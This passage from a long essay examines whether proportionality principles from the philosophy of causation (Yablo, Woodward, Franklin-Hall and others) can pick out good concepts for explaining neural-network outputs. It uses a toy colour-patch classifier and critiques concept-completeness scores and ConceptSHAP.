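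Jäger repairs the account with conditions closer to Yablo's. We test whether being crimson was required by asking what would have happened if the disk had been red but not crimson. The pigeon would still have pecked, whatever else was in the box, so being crimson was not required. A cause is enough for its effect if the effect requires none of the cause's realisers. On this version, high-level states can still be causes, but never together with their realisers, because if a state is enough, none of its realisers is required, and so none of them is a cause. The exclusion principle is therefore true. One drawback is that causes become long conjunctions. Being red is not enough for a peck, because the pigeon must also be able to move, be close to the target and be able to see it.

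Someone could also invent a more general cause, such as "red or with a worm attached", which would have been enough for a peck even without red. Jäger excludes such patchwork properties, and so needs an account of which properties are natural. Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, makes a similar exclusion but keeps only the half of the principle that requires a cause to be enough for its effect, so a cause may contain unnecessary detail.

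Vaassen gives the example of Dougie, who wears a hat every weekday but boots only on Fridays. One Friday he checks his calendar and puts on both. It seems true that he wore the hat because the calendar showed it was Friday, and also true that he wore it because the calendar showed it was a weekday. But it seems false that he wore the boots because it was a weekday. So a fact that is more specific than necessary can still cause an effect alongside a more general fact, but a fact that is too general cannot cause it.

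This fits what we use causes for. A scarlet target leads to a peck in many different circumstances, but a coloured target does so only when the colour is a shade of red. On this view, the exact activations and representing red both cause "stop" in the patch network, but representing red does not cause it in the stricter network. Vaassen admits that the halfway principle does not solve the exclusion problem by itself, but it makes Kim's principle look false, since a state and its realiser can share an effect. It also means that a high-level state is not a cause merely because its realiser is one, and that we can in principle test whether the high-level state is a cause.

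### Can anyone intervene on a concept?

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner uses interventionists' own definition of an intervention to make a version of the exclusion argument against them. To find out whether representing red causes the output, he argues, we have to change the representation without affecting the output by another route. But nobody can move the sum from above 1 to below it without changing the activations, and the activations affect the output. He concludes that there is no proper intervention on the representation, so the representation is not a cause.

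Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, replies that two variables belong in the same causal model only if we could set each independently of the other. We cannot do this with the representation and the exact activations, because activations of 0.9 and 0.6 rule out a sum below 1. They therefore belong in separate models, and when we intervene on the representation, we have to avoid only the rival routes that can appear in the same model as it. One argument for this rule is that we can always define new variables that are logically tied to a given one, and if we had to hold all of them fixed, no variable would count as a cause.

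So an interventionist may reject exclusion, but Weslake finds that this exposes a weakness in interventionism when what a state represents depends partly on something outside the system. For example, the meaning of a pocket calculator's symbols depends on its physical state and on how people interpret them. If we hold the interpretation fixed and change the physical state, both the meaning and the displayed result may change, so the meaning counts as a cause under the interventionist test. Yet meanings do not cause a calculator's results, and changing only the interpretation would leave the display the same.

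Interventionists cannot reject every case of this form, because the presence of air causes a struck match to light even though changing the gases other than oxygen would make no difference. Interventionists still need to explain why mental states are like the air and not like the calculator's meanings.

The same problem arises when we say that a state "represents the patch as red". A sum above 1 affects the output whatever we call it. But if it represents red partly because researchers chose to read it that way, the fact that it represents red may have no effect on the output, like the meanings in the calculator example. An experiment on the activations can therefore show that a state affects the output without showing that we have named it correctly.

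### Superproportionality

Yablo worries about a related argument. Someone wants water and reaches for a glass. On an imaginary planet where a different liquid fills the lakes, a person in the same internal state would want that liquid and reach in the same way. So the internal state seems enough to cause the reaching, and the fact that the desire is for water seems to be an unnecessary detail. Yablo uses proportionality to defend mental causes against brain states, but here it seems to count against mental causes.

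Yablo answers that proportionality compares a cause only with more general and more specific versions of itself. A desire for water may require so little of what goes on inside a person that no internal state is a more general version of it. To rule out the desire as a cause, we would then need a much stronger principle, superproportionality, which requires a cause to screen off every other candidate and not be screened off by any of them.

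He thinks this principle would eliminate almost every cause. Bertrand Russell observed that there is always something between a cause and a later effect, and that once the intermediate event has occurred, it makes no difference whether the earlier one did. If this disqualified the earlier event, no cause could come before its effect. In a neural network, each layer's activations screen off those of the layer before, so under this principle only the last step of the calculation could cause the output. The fact that a later layer determines the output therefore doesn't rule out a concept represented at an earlier layer as a cause.

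Yablo also gives a rough calculation, which assumes that any candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other. A candidate survives a comparison if it screens off its rival and the rival does not screen it off, which has a probability of 1/4. With n candidates, each survives all its comparisons with probability (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹. If the outcomes for different candidates were independent, the probability that none survives would be (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ, or 56 per cent for two candidates and 98 per cent for five. They are not quite independent, because two candidates cannot both survive a comparison with each other. The corrected formula, 1 − n(1/4)ⁿ⁻¹, gives 50 per cent for two candidates and still 98 per cent for five. The starting assumption is arbitrary, as Yablo partly concedes, but the calculation shows how quickly the demand becomes hard to meet as the number of candidates grows.

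### What an experiment can settle

For a network, the dispute depends largely on what happens when an experimenter replaces the activations that realise a concept with others that realise the same concept. Researchers can do this in real networks using methods associated with causal abstraction. They have to state the range of replacements they consider, since Jäger's objections show how much depends on it. A concept's effect may stay the same across the activations that ordinary pictures produce but vary across stranger ones.

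Suppose the output stays the same under every replacement in the range but changes when the concept changes. List and Menzies, Vaassen, and Woodward would then all accept the concept as a cause, and Jäger would accept it as at least part of one. Only Vaassen and Woodward would also accept the exact activations as causes.

If some replacements change the output, List and Menzies, Jäger and Vaassen all consider the concept too general to be a cause. Woodward's minimal condition still allows it to be a cause, though a less proportional one. Woodward can also treat a concept as nearly autonomous if only one replacement in a thousand changes the output, whereas for List and Menzies a single such change in a close situation disqualifies it.

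Neither result would persuade someone who agrees with Kim that causes produce their effects. They could accept that the output depends on "red" under every replacement and still hold that the activations alone produced the output each time.

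## Does proportionality pick out a useful vocabulary?

The patch network's output depends on whether the patch is red, on whether it is scarlet, and on the exact activations. Proportionality was supposed to explain why "red" is the better concept to cite. Some critics argue that it gives no good reason to prefer the coarser concept. Others argue that a version strong enough to give such a reason favours concepts so general that they explain almost nothing.

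### Scarlet rather than what?

*Against proportionality* (Sober and Shapiro, 2012) starts from the idea that causal claims are contrastive. On this view, a full causal claim says that this rather than that caused one outcome rather than another. "The patch's being scarlet caused the 'stop'" is therefore incomplete, like "Leeds is further north". It is true if we add "rather than its being navy", because a navy patch gets "go", but false if we add "rather than its being crimson".

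Yablo objected to citing "scarlet" as the cause because crimson would have had the same effect. The claim "scarlet rather than navy" avoids this objection because it implies nothing about crimson. Sober and Shapiro use this contrastive view against two defences of proportionality, one on which disproportionate claims are false and one on which they merely communicate poorly. Maslen also considers whether contrasts could explain the appeal of Yablo's examples without any special constraint on causes.

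Another of their examples, which Blanchard (2020) recounts in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, has two numerical variables. Y is 6 when X is 3 or 22. Suppose X is 3. Saying that Y is 6 because X is either 3 or 22 hardly seems better than saying that Y is 6 because X is 3. Yet parsimony requires different values of a cause to always go with different values of its effect, so we would have to merge 3 and 22 into one value. This example led Woodward to drop the parsimony requirement.

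However, the two colours are not equivalent on the contrastive view. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* proves that, under certain conditions, the coarser contrastive claim entails the finer ones. If being red rather than not red makes the patch network output "stop" rather than "go", then so does being scarlet rather than navy, scarlet rather than sky, crimson rather than navy, and crimson rather than sky. None of these four claims entails the claim about red. So Sober and Shapiro have a good case against anyone who thinks that "scarlet" cannot be a cause, but a weaker one against Woodward, who only ranks "red" above it.

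### Franklin-Hall's dilemma

Interventionists let almost anything count as a variable if it can take at least two values. Franklin-Hall (2014) uses this freedom in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. For each proposed requirement for good explanations, she constructs a variable that meets it but that no scientist would use.

She begins with Woodward's earlier definition of proportionality, which required the values of the cause to match those of the effect one-to-one. Her variable with the values scarlet and cyan meets it, since Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. We can construct such a variable for any event by pairing the actual state of affairs, in as much detail as we like, with any equally detailed state that would have changed the outcome. In the patch network, we could pair the activations 0.9 and 0.6, which scarlet produces, with 0.2 and 0.1,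 which navy produces. These two values match "stop" and "go" one-to-one, so the definition gives us no reason to prefer "red" even to exact activations.

The obvious fix is to also require exhaustivity, meaning that the values of the cause cover all the ways the effect, or its absence, might come about. This counts against a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan, because it leaves out crimson and green. But "red or not red" also leaves out some causes, since Sophie would peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. So exhaustivity favours a still more general variable, with one value for "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and another for "none of these".

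Franklin-Hall thinks almost every event has this structure. Ecologists might explain a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers. A flood, hunters, rabbit influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens could also have caused the fall. On the repaired account, the best explanation would be that at least one of these things happened. No ecologist would accept that, because it leaves open which one did.

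Perhaps we can use stability to choose a sensible level. A red target makes Sophie peck only if there is enough light, and food may make her peck only if the air carries its smell. The claim about the combined variable depends on both conditions, so the claim about red is more stable. We might then hope that the best balance between exhaustivity and stability is at the middle level, "red".

But we can write the conditions into the variable. Its first value is "a red target in good light, or food in moving air, or ...", listing every complete situation in which Sophie would peck. Its second value covers every situation in which she would not. This variable matches her behaviour one to one, is exhaustive, and is perfectly stable because no background conditions remain that could disrupt it. It satisfies all three requirements completely, so we don't need to balance them against each other.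 Molière mocked the idea that opium makes people drowsy because it has a "dormitive virtue". Franklin-Hall remarks that, by these standards, part of the problem with that explanation is that it contains too much information.

### "Patch the network calls stop"

Franklin-Hall writes about pigeons and rabbits, but we can apply her argument to neural networks. For example, the concept "patch the network classifies as stop" has the value 1 for every such patch and 0 for every other patch.

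The concept "patch for which the network outputs 'stop'" fits the output perfectly. It contains no unnecessary detail, because its two values go with different outputs. It is also stable, because it still fits in the version of the patch network that outputs "stop" in dim light only for scarlet patches, where "red" fails in dim pictures. Once we fix the concept's value, no further fact about the pixels makes any difference to the output. But the concept explains nothing, because if we ask why the network output "stop", the answer is only that the patch was one for which it outputs "stop".

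Interventionists can object that a cause must be distinct from its effect. Blanchard's version of this requirement is that every value of the cause must be logically compatible with every value of the effect. The concept "patch the network calls 'stop'" fails this requirement because such a patch cannot, without contradiction, be labelled "go", so the concept is not a candidate cause of the label.

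We can avoid this problem by listing the pictures instead of mentioning the output. Suppose a network gives "stop" to red patches, to a certain pattern of dots and to photographs of brick walls. The concept "red patch, dot pattern or brick wall" fits its outputs perfectly. It is also distinct from them, since a network with other weights might have given "go" to a brick wall. For a real image classifier, the complete list would be too long to write down, so it fails Woodward's requirement that an explanation display what the effect depends on. The three-entry list can be written down and doesn't mention the output, but it still seems a bad explanation of why one red patch got "stop".

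### Is the more general concept really more informative?

Blanchard argues that interventionists never had a reason to want exhaustivity in Franklin-Hall's sense. On their view, an explanation should identify the interventions that would have changed the outcome. We can adapt his pigeon example to a network that outputs "stop" for any red patch and for any patch with a white sticker, whatever its colour. Suppose the network has just output "stop" for a scarlet patch with no sticker.

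Saying "because it was red" implies that just painting the patch blue would have changed the output. "Because it was red or had a sticker" leaves this open, since it doesn't rule out that the patch was blue with a sticker. Intervening on this broader variable requires control of both the paint and the sticker. So the broader concept adds some information but loses some too. Replacing "scarlet rather than navy" with "red rather than not red" involves no comparable loss, because turning a patch navy is one way of making it not red.

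Blanchard therefore values exhaustivity only when it adds alternatives, meaning situations that exclude those already covered. Scarlet is an alternative to crimson, but having a sticker is compatible with any colour, so "red" and "red or with a sticker" are tied. To break the tie, he adds that an explanation should not suggest interventions that would have made no difference. Citing "red or with a sticker" suggests that a sticker might have been responsible, when there was no sticker.

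*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* questions the distinction this depends on. We can redescribe the broader concept as "red, or not red but with a sticker". The new description covers the same patches, but its two parts exclude each other.

Networks raise a further difficulty for Blanchard's defence, which works well when the extra entries in a variable are features that can occur together, such as colour and stickers, but less well when they are whole pictures. A pigeon can see a red target while someone tickles her, but a picture cannot be both a plain red patch and a photograph of a brick wall, so the pictures in a list are alternatives in his sense. If we start with a variable that covers only plain patches, his version of exhaustivity favours extending it to the dot pattern and the brick wall.

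Blanchard limits his claim to explanations of single events. He thinks a list of everything that makes pigeons peck is a perfectly good answer to the question of why they peck in general. So "red or with a sticker" can be a good summary of how the network behaves but a poor explanation of its response to one plain scarlet patch.

### Which possibilities count?

Another way to block both halves of the dilemma is to be stricter about variables. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, proposes two constraints. Exhaustivity requires the object to have at least one of the variable's values, and exclusivity requires it to have at most one. Under exclusivity, two things that could occur together belong in separate variables, which is a reason not to combine red targets and tickling in one.

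Both constraints depend on which possibilities are considered. If Sophie's targets can be any colour, a target may be neither scarlet nor cyan, so Franklin-Hall's two-value variable is not exhaustive and is ruled out. But if the targets come from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, the variable is exhaustive, and being scarlet is proportional to the peck.

McDonald uses the same idea to defend the strong view that every cause is proportional to its effect. Thomas Bontly, and later McDonnell, had objected that hemlock would then not count as the cause of Socrates' death, because another poison would also have killed him. McDonald replies that when we say the hemlock killed him, we normally assume that the alternative was no poison. McDonnell and Weslake doubt that people make such assumptions, because people agree about these cases even though the stories don't state the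 alternatives. McDonald answers that listeners fill in the alternatives in similar ways because they assume each detail in a story is relevant.

For a network, this means that whether a concept is proportional depends on which inputs we consider. "Red" may be exactly right for pictures of plain patches but too narrow for all possible arrangements of pixels, because some patterns that nobody would call red also make the network answer "stop". Franklin-Hall anticipated that her opponents might restrict the possibilities and warned that this is hard to do in a principled way. It may be easier for a network with a known job, because engineers can say, for example, that they want to explain its responses to pictures from a car's camera.

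### What else could rule out the lists?

Woodward's 2018 definition ranks "red or not" above "scarlet or cyan" because pecking depends on other colours too. But pecking also depends on the food and the tickling, so Woodward needs a separate reason not to combine them with redness. Rubenstein's companion survey, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, finds that reason in Woodward's advice that scientists use separate variables for factors that they can change independently and that work through different pathways. The survey points out that we then need to know what counts as one pathway. In a network, investigators can at least check whether the same units respond to red paint and to stickers.

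One of two other limits Franklin-Hall considers is metaphysical and would allow only "natural" properties, those that mark real divisions in the world. She suspects that philosophers would just copy their list of natural properties from the sciences. Rubenstein raises another worry, using the example of a pigeon that pecks at red and yellow targets. If physicists discovered that all and only red or yellow things reflect a special kind of photon that the pigeon can't detect, "red or yellow" would turn out to be more natural than we thought, but it would explain the pecking no better.

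The survey also discusses cohesion, or how similar a concept's cases are to one another. On one version, a concept is cohesive if we can move gradually between any two of its cases without leaving it. Red passes this test because we can get from scarlet to crimson through other reds, but the list "a red patch or a brick wall" fails because we would have to pass through pictures that are neither. Requiring cohesion would exclude many such lists. But the test needs a measure of similarity, and pictures that look alike to people may differ greatly in their pixels or activations.

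The other limit Franklin-Hall considers is pragmatic. The philosopher John Campbell has suggested that we prefer variables we can manipulate, as when we change someone's behaviour by talking to them instead of altering their neurons. Franklin-Hall objects that the right level of explanation would then depend on the tools we happen to have.

Limiting a vocabulary to concepts that people can grasp is also a pragmatic restriction, and it invites a similar complaint. The restriction seems acceptable for explanations addressed to people, since a concept that nobody can apply would not help them. But the lists are then excluded by the limits of people's understanding rather than by proportionality. We can use proportionality to rank "red" against "coloured" once both are in the vocabulary, but not to decide which concepts to admit.

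### Causal feature learning

Researchers in machine learning have tried to construct the concepts from the network's or animal's behaviour instead of choosing them in advance. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) describes a way to find the visual cause of a behaviour. For example, we might want to know what in a camera image makes a self-driving car stop, when we start with only pixel values.

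The method groups images by their effects. Let Y be the behaviour, and let p(Y = y | do(x)) be the probability that Y takes the value y when an experimenter sets the image to x. Two images x₁ and x₂ belong to the same group if and only if

p(Y = y | do(x₁)) = p(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y.

The cause is the variable whose values are these groups. In the patch network, setting the patch to scarlet or crimson gives "stop" with probability 1, and setting it to navy or sky gives "stop" with probability 0. The method therefore produces two groups, the reds and the blues, even if nobody has supplied the concept of red.

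Chalupka and colleagues also define a manipulator function, which takes an image and a desired effect and returns the most similar image that has that effect. For a scarlet patch and the effect "go", it would return whichever of navy and sky is closer to scarlet by the chosen measure. If the altered images have the desired effect, this is strong evidence that the method has found the right cause. Researchers can also add the new images to their data and learn from them.

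*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* connects this method to Yablo. An experimenter can pick any image in a group and get the same effect, so membership of the group is enough for the effect. The groups are also as large as they can be without losing this property, so the method finds the coarsest variable that is still enough for the effect. This is a version of Yablo's proportional cause.

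If a network always gives the same output for the same picture, however, each picture gets "stop" with probability 1 or 0, so causal feature learning sorts all possible pictures into those that get "stop" and those that get "go". The resulting concept is "picture the network labels 'stop'". In the example with four shades, this group happens to match a colour we already know, and we learn something by noticing the match. But a group drawn from millions of varied pictures may match nothing we can recognise. Causal feature learning finds the boundary a concept has to follow, but someone still has to find a concept that follows it.

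### Ambiguous interventions

The same framework explains what is wrong with "scarlet or not". Suppose we measure how much being scarlet matters to the patch network by replacing scarlet with other shades and seeing how often the output changes. Only two of the three other shades, navy and sky, change the output, so the result depends on how often we choose each shade.

When the three shades are equally likely, the probability of "stop" after the change is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. Before the change it was 1, so the average effect is 2/3. This number depends on how often the person repainting the patches chooses each shade, as well as on the network. If they choose crimson with probability q, the average effect is 1 − q.

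| How often the new shade is crimson | Average effect of making a scarlet patch "not scarlet" |
|---|---|
| never | 1 |
| one time in three | 2/3 |
| nine times in ten | 1/10 |

The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call such interventions ambiguous, because the instruction "make it not scarlet" can be carried out in ways that have different effects. "Make it not red" doesn't specify a shade either, but the shades it allows, navy and sky, both give "go", so the average effect is 1 whichever we choose. The problem with "scarlet or not" is therefore that the value "not scarlet" is too general.

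An average can also hide an effect completely. In 2007, Shapiro and Sober imagined a high-level state with two equally likely realisers. One gives the effect a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.9, for an average of 0.6. If the alternative high-level state also gives the effect a probability of 0.6, switching between the two states makes no difference on average. Shapiro and Sober concluded that a high-level variable can make no difference even when the low-level one does. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* objects that this is true of only one way of switching. An experimenter who always used the second realiser would raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Someone who tests a concept in a network and finds an average effect of zero should therefore check whether the individual effects cancel out.

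### Leaving out what makes a difference

So far, the best concept has been one that loses no information about the output. Causal feature learning separates two images if their effects differ at all. Suppose the patch network outputs "stop" with probability 0.99 for scarlet, 0.90 for crimson and 0 for the blues. The method now has to separate scarlet from crimson, so "red" is too coarse.

In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo think proportionality is stricter than people are in practice. We say that smoking causes lung cancer without specifying how many cigarettes someone smokes, for how long, or how much tar they contain, although all of these affect the risk. They call this lossy compression, by analogy with computer files made smaller by permanently discarding some detail.

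They discuss a measure of proportionality based on the average information, in bits, that an intervention on the cause provides about the effect. If the four shades are equally likely in the original patch network, "exact shade" and "red or not" each provide 1 bit, which is all the information there is about the output, while "scarlet or not" provides only 0.31. In the random version, "exact shade" provides 0.86 bits and "red or not" provides 0.84. The exact shade scores slightly higher, but most people would surely give up 0.02 bits for a simpler explanation.

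Whether someone should treat scarlet and crimson alike depends on what they want to do. Kinney and Lombrozo imagine that one brand of cigarettes is slightly more dangerous than the others. Someone who wants to avoid cancer will not smoke any of them, and might pay nothing to learn about the brands. Similarly, a pedestrian can treat scarlet and crimson alike if both nearly always produce a "stop". An engineer who must keep failures below 5 per cent has to distinguish them, because the network fails on 1 per cent of scarlet patches and 10 per cent of crimson ones.

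When they wrote, Kinney and Lombrozo knew of no study that had directly tested whether people compress general causal claims in this way, but they cite some suggestive evidence. In a 2013 experiment by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, people who had to explain why things belonged to a category were more likely to rely on a single feature that fitted most cases than on an "either-or" rule that fitted all of them. If people treat networks similarly, they may prefer "red" to "red, or a brick wall" even when the longer concept is more accurate. Their explanations would then be easier to use but would leave out the brick walls.

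Woodward replied that the cases he had in mind lose almost no information. A gas's temperature and volume determine its pressure almost perfectly, so we can ignore its individual molecules whatever our purposes are. He agrees that people also accept real losses of information for simplicity, but doubts that there is one correct trade-off between the two. For networks, this suggests reporting how much a vocabulary leaves out, so that readers can decide whether the loss matters to them.

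### One vocabulary for several outputs

In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock questions whether the cause itself has to be coarse. He describes a picture that weighs 32 pounds and falls because its hook can support only 20. Yablo's principle favours "it weighed more than 20 pounds" as the cause. We could instead give the exact weight and add a dependency claim, a rule for how the effect varies with the cause. Here the rule is that the picture falls if it weighs more than 20 pounds and stays up otherwise. Together, the exact weight and the rule describe both what happened and what would have happened at other weights, without omitting anything.

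He thinks the exact weight is often the better variable because we can reuse it to explain other effects, such as how much it costs to post the picture, whether someone can lift it and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. "More than 20 pounds" was made to fit a single effect. So was "patch the network calls stop", which can explain only the "stop".

Woodward accepts this and concludes that we should probably apply proportionality to groups of variables, not only to one cause and one effect at a time. A network with many outputs needs a vocabulary that works for all of them. Suppose the patch network has a second output, which is "light" for scarlet and sky and "dark" for crimson and navy. "Red or not" is proportional to the first output and "light or dark" to the second. Hitchcock would use the exact shade for both. But the two coarse concepts together also identify the shade, since scarlet,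 for example, is the only light red, and with them we can still explain a "stop" by redness alone.

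## What does a completeness score measure?

A completeness score measures how well someone could match a network's performance using only the concepts in a vocabulary, and so how much the vocabulary leaves out. Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced the score in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to go beyond TCAV, an earlier method that measures how often a small shift of the activations in a concept's direction would raise the network's score for a class. In a 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues explain that TCAV can show that a concept is related to a class, but that several concepts may each be mildly related to it while the most important one remains undiscovered.

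### The formula

As before, h computes the activations at some layer and g computes the output from them. Yeh and colleagues represent each concept by a direction in activation space, which is a list with one number for each activation. To score an input for a concept, they multiply each activation by the matching number and add the products. A high total means the activations point in the concept's direction. They set low totals to zero, because a low total indicates only that the concept is absent, and then rescale the rest. For images, they do this separately for many overlapping regions. The resulting list of concept scores is v(x).

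A map D then turns the concept scores back into activations, and g computes an output from those. (Yeh and colleagues call this map g, a letter that already stands for the second half of the network here.) The completeness score is

η = (sup_D P[y = class(g(D(v(x))))] − a) / (P[y = class(f(x))] − a).

Here y is the true label, "class" picks the class with the highest output, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. The term sup_D is the best accuracy any D can achieve. Suppose a network with two equally common classes is right 90 per cent of the time, and the best map from the concept scores is right 88 per cent of the time. The completeness score is then (0.88 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.95.

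The completeness score rests on the idea of a sufficient statistic, a summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about a particular question. For example, to estimate how often a coin lands heads from 100 tosses, we need only the number of heads, because the order of the tosses adds no information. Yeh and colleagues assume that if a set of concepts is complete, its concept scores are a sufficient statistic for the network's output. This resembles Woodward's conditional irrelevance, except that his condition is about what would happen under interventions, while sufficiency is about what someone could infer from unaltered inputs.

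### Sharing the score among concepts

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which nearly all the right concepts together score 0. An input has m yes-or-no features, each present half the time and independent of the others. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of features are present and 0 otherwise, a function called exclusive or (XOR). If all m features are in the vocabulary, the score is 1. Suppose m is ten and we leave one feature out. If four of the other nine are present, the output is 1 if the tenth is present and 0 if it is absent. Both are equally likely, so we can only guess, and the nine concepts score 0. Yet changing any one of the nine alone would always change the output. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the concepts have no effect on the output.

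This example also makes it hard to say how much each concept contributes. If we add the ten features one at a time, the first nine add nothing and the last adds everything, whichever it is. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Their version, ConceptSHAP, considers every order in which the concepts could join the vocabulary and averages how much the score rises when a given concept joins. The share of concept i is

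sᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where S runs over every set of concepts that excludes i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the XOR example, each feature gets 1/m.

ConceptSHAP is the only rule with four properties:

- The shares add up to the completeness score of the whole vocabulary.
- Two concepts get equal shares if they always add the same amount.
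- A concept that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If we combine two completeness scores in a weighted sum, the shares combine in the same way.

### Shapes and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also used completeness to search for concepts. Their algorithm adjusts the directions and the map together to make the correct labels as probable as possible. It also favours directions that differ from one another, and it favours a direction more when the image regions closest to it resemble each other.

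They tested it on artificial images that contained up to 15 kinds of shape. Each image had 15 labels, all of which depended on the same five shapes. One label, for example, applied if exactly one of two particular shapes was present. Twenty graduate students looked at the image regions closest to each direction and chose the shape they shared. The eight students who saw this algorithm's five directions all identified the five relevant shapes. With four other methods, students identified between 2.75 and 3.9 of the relevant shapes on average. However, each shape appeared independently of the others, so no irrelevant shape could stand in for a relevant one.

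Another experiment used a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90 per cent accuracy. Four directions together had a completeness score of 0.97. The closest phrases were mostly negative for two of the directions and mostly positive for the other two. Yeh and colleagues then took one concept at a time and added five of its typical phrases to the end of every test review. Before this change, the average prediction was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

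| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP share | Average prediction after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

(The shares should add up to 0.97 but add up to 0.90, perhaps because Yeh and colleagues estimated them by regression.)

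The predictions all moved in the expected direction, which is some evidence that the output depends on the concepts. But the second concept had the larger share even though the first had the larger effect on predictions. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second helps identify mildly negative reviews that the first misses. If so, a concept's share depends on what the other concepts cover, and does not measure how strongly the concept affects the output.

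### Scores for the coloured patches

We can calculate a simplified score for the patch network by using the concepts' true values instead of scores computed from activations, and by counting matches with the network's output instead of matches with the correct labels. The network outputs "stop" for half of the patches, so guessing is right half the time.

For "scarlet or not", the best rule is to answer "stop" for scarlet and "go" otherwise. It is right about scarlet, navy and sky and wrong about crimson, so its accuracy is 3/4 and its score is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves a general formula for one yes-or-no concept and a classifier with two outputs, coded as +1 and −1. The best accuracy is

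1/2 + 1/2 × (|average output when present| × P(present) + |average output when absent| × P(absent)).

For scarlet, this formula gives 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4) = 3/4, as before, and it doesn't require fitting a map.

| Concept | Score on data set A | Score on data set B |
|---|---|---|
| exact shade | 1 | 1 |
| red or not | 1 | 1 |
| scarlet or not | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| coloured or not | 0 | 0 |
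| octagon or not | 0 | 1 |

Missing detail lowers the score, but surplus detail does not. "Exact shade" scores as well as "red or not", and so would a complete list of pixel values. Adding a concept can never lower this simplified score, because we can always choose a rule that ignores the new concept. In Yablo's terms, the score tests whether the concepts are enough for the output, but not whether something less would also be enough. Limiting the number of concepts would not solve this problem, since "exact shade" and "red or not" are each a single concept.

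The score also doesn't distinguish a cause from something that merely correlates with it. "Octagon or not" scores 1 on data set B, although the network ignores shape. ConceptSHAP has the same fault. If the vocabulary consists of "red or not" and "octagon or not", "red or not" gets a share of 1 on data set A. On data set B, whichever concept comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 1/2.

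Yeh and colleagues' experiment with photographs of 50 kinds of animal leaves a similar doubt. One direction, whose closest image regions showed grass, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The network may use grass to recognise these animals, but they often appear in grass, so the direction could help someone predict the label even if the network did not use it.

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used an adapted version of ConceptSHAP to estimate how much a language model's rating of a restaurant review depended on what the review said about food, service, ambiance and noise. They compared these estimates with how the rating changed when people edited a review to change just one of the four concepts. A simpler method, which looked up a different review with the qualities the edit was meant to produce, predicted the change better. The comparison was somewhat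 unfair to ConceptSHAP, because only the simpler method was given the direction of the change. Still, the result is a reason not to read ConceptSHAP's numbers as measures of the concepts' effects.

### Correct labels or the network's own outputs?

The original formula counts how often the concepts lead to the correct label, but an explanation of the network should also account for its mistakes. In the film experiment, if guessing is right half the time, a score of 0.97 means that the concepts gave the correct label for 88.8 per cent of reviews, compared with 90 per cent for the network. With that same score, the two could have disagreed on as few as 1.2 per cent of reviews, if the concepts gave the wrong label wherever the network did, or as many as 21.2 per cent, if they were never wrong on the same review.

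A concept that the network ignores can even score higher than the one it uses. Suppose "stop" is the correct label for octagons, three-quarters of red patches are octagons and three-quarters of blue patches are circles. The patch network still classifies by colour, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. "Red or not" gives the same accuracy and scores 1. Suppose the layer also has an activation for shape, which the rest of the network ignores. A map can turn "octagon" into the activations for scarlet and "circle" into those for navy, so the network gives the correct label every time. "Octagon or not" therefore scores (1 − 0.5)/(0.75 − 0.5) = 2.

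We can avoid this problem by replacing the true label in the formula with the network's own output. "Red or not" then scores 1, and "octagon or not" scores 0.5. The second score is still above 0 because shape and colour go together in three-quarters of the patches.

### How much of the work does the map do?

Yeh and colleagues mapped the concept scores back to activations and fed these into the second half of the original network, instead of training a new classifier to predict labels directly from the scores. They did this partly so that the completeness score would reflect the original network. But this does not constrain the map much, because for each class it needs only one set of activations that makes the network output that class. A flexible map can predict the class from the concept scores and then produce those activations.

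For example, suppose the vocabulary for the patch network consists of "scarlet or sky" and "scarlet or navy". Each concept on its own scores 0. Together they identify the shade, since scarlet has both properties, crimson has neither, sky has only the first, and navy has only the second. A flexible map can therefore give "stop" when both concepts are present or both are absent, so the vocabulary scores 1. But the network adds two activations and checks whether the sum exceeds 1, and never combines the concepts in this way.

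If we allow only maps that compute weighted sums, the best one gets three of the four shades right, and the score falls to 0.5. So a completeness score means little unless we know which maps were allowed. For their map, Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units.

### Random concepts

A vocabulary can also score well just because it has many concepts. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, used CLIP, a network that represents images and phrases in the same space so that matching ones are close together. They measured how close photographs of 200 bird species were to various phrases, then trained a classifier on these measurements. With 512 phrases, random English words worked as well as descriptions written by the language model GPT-3. Halving the number of phrases made little difference, but with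 64 the random words did much worse.

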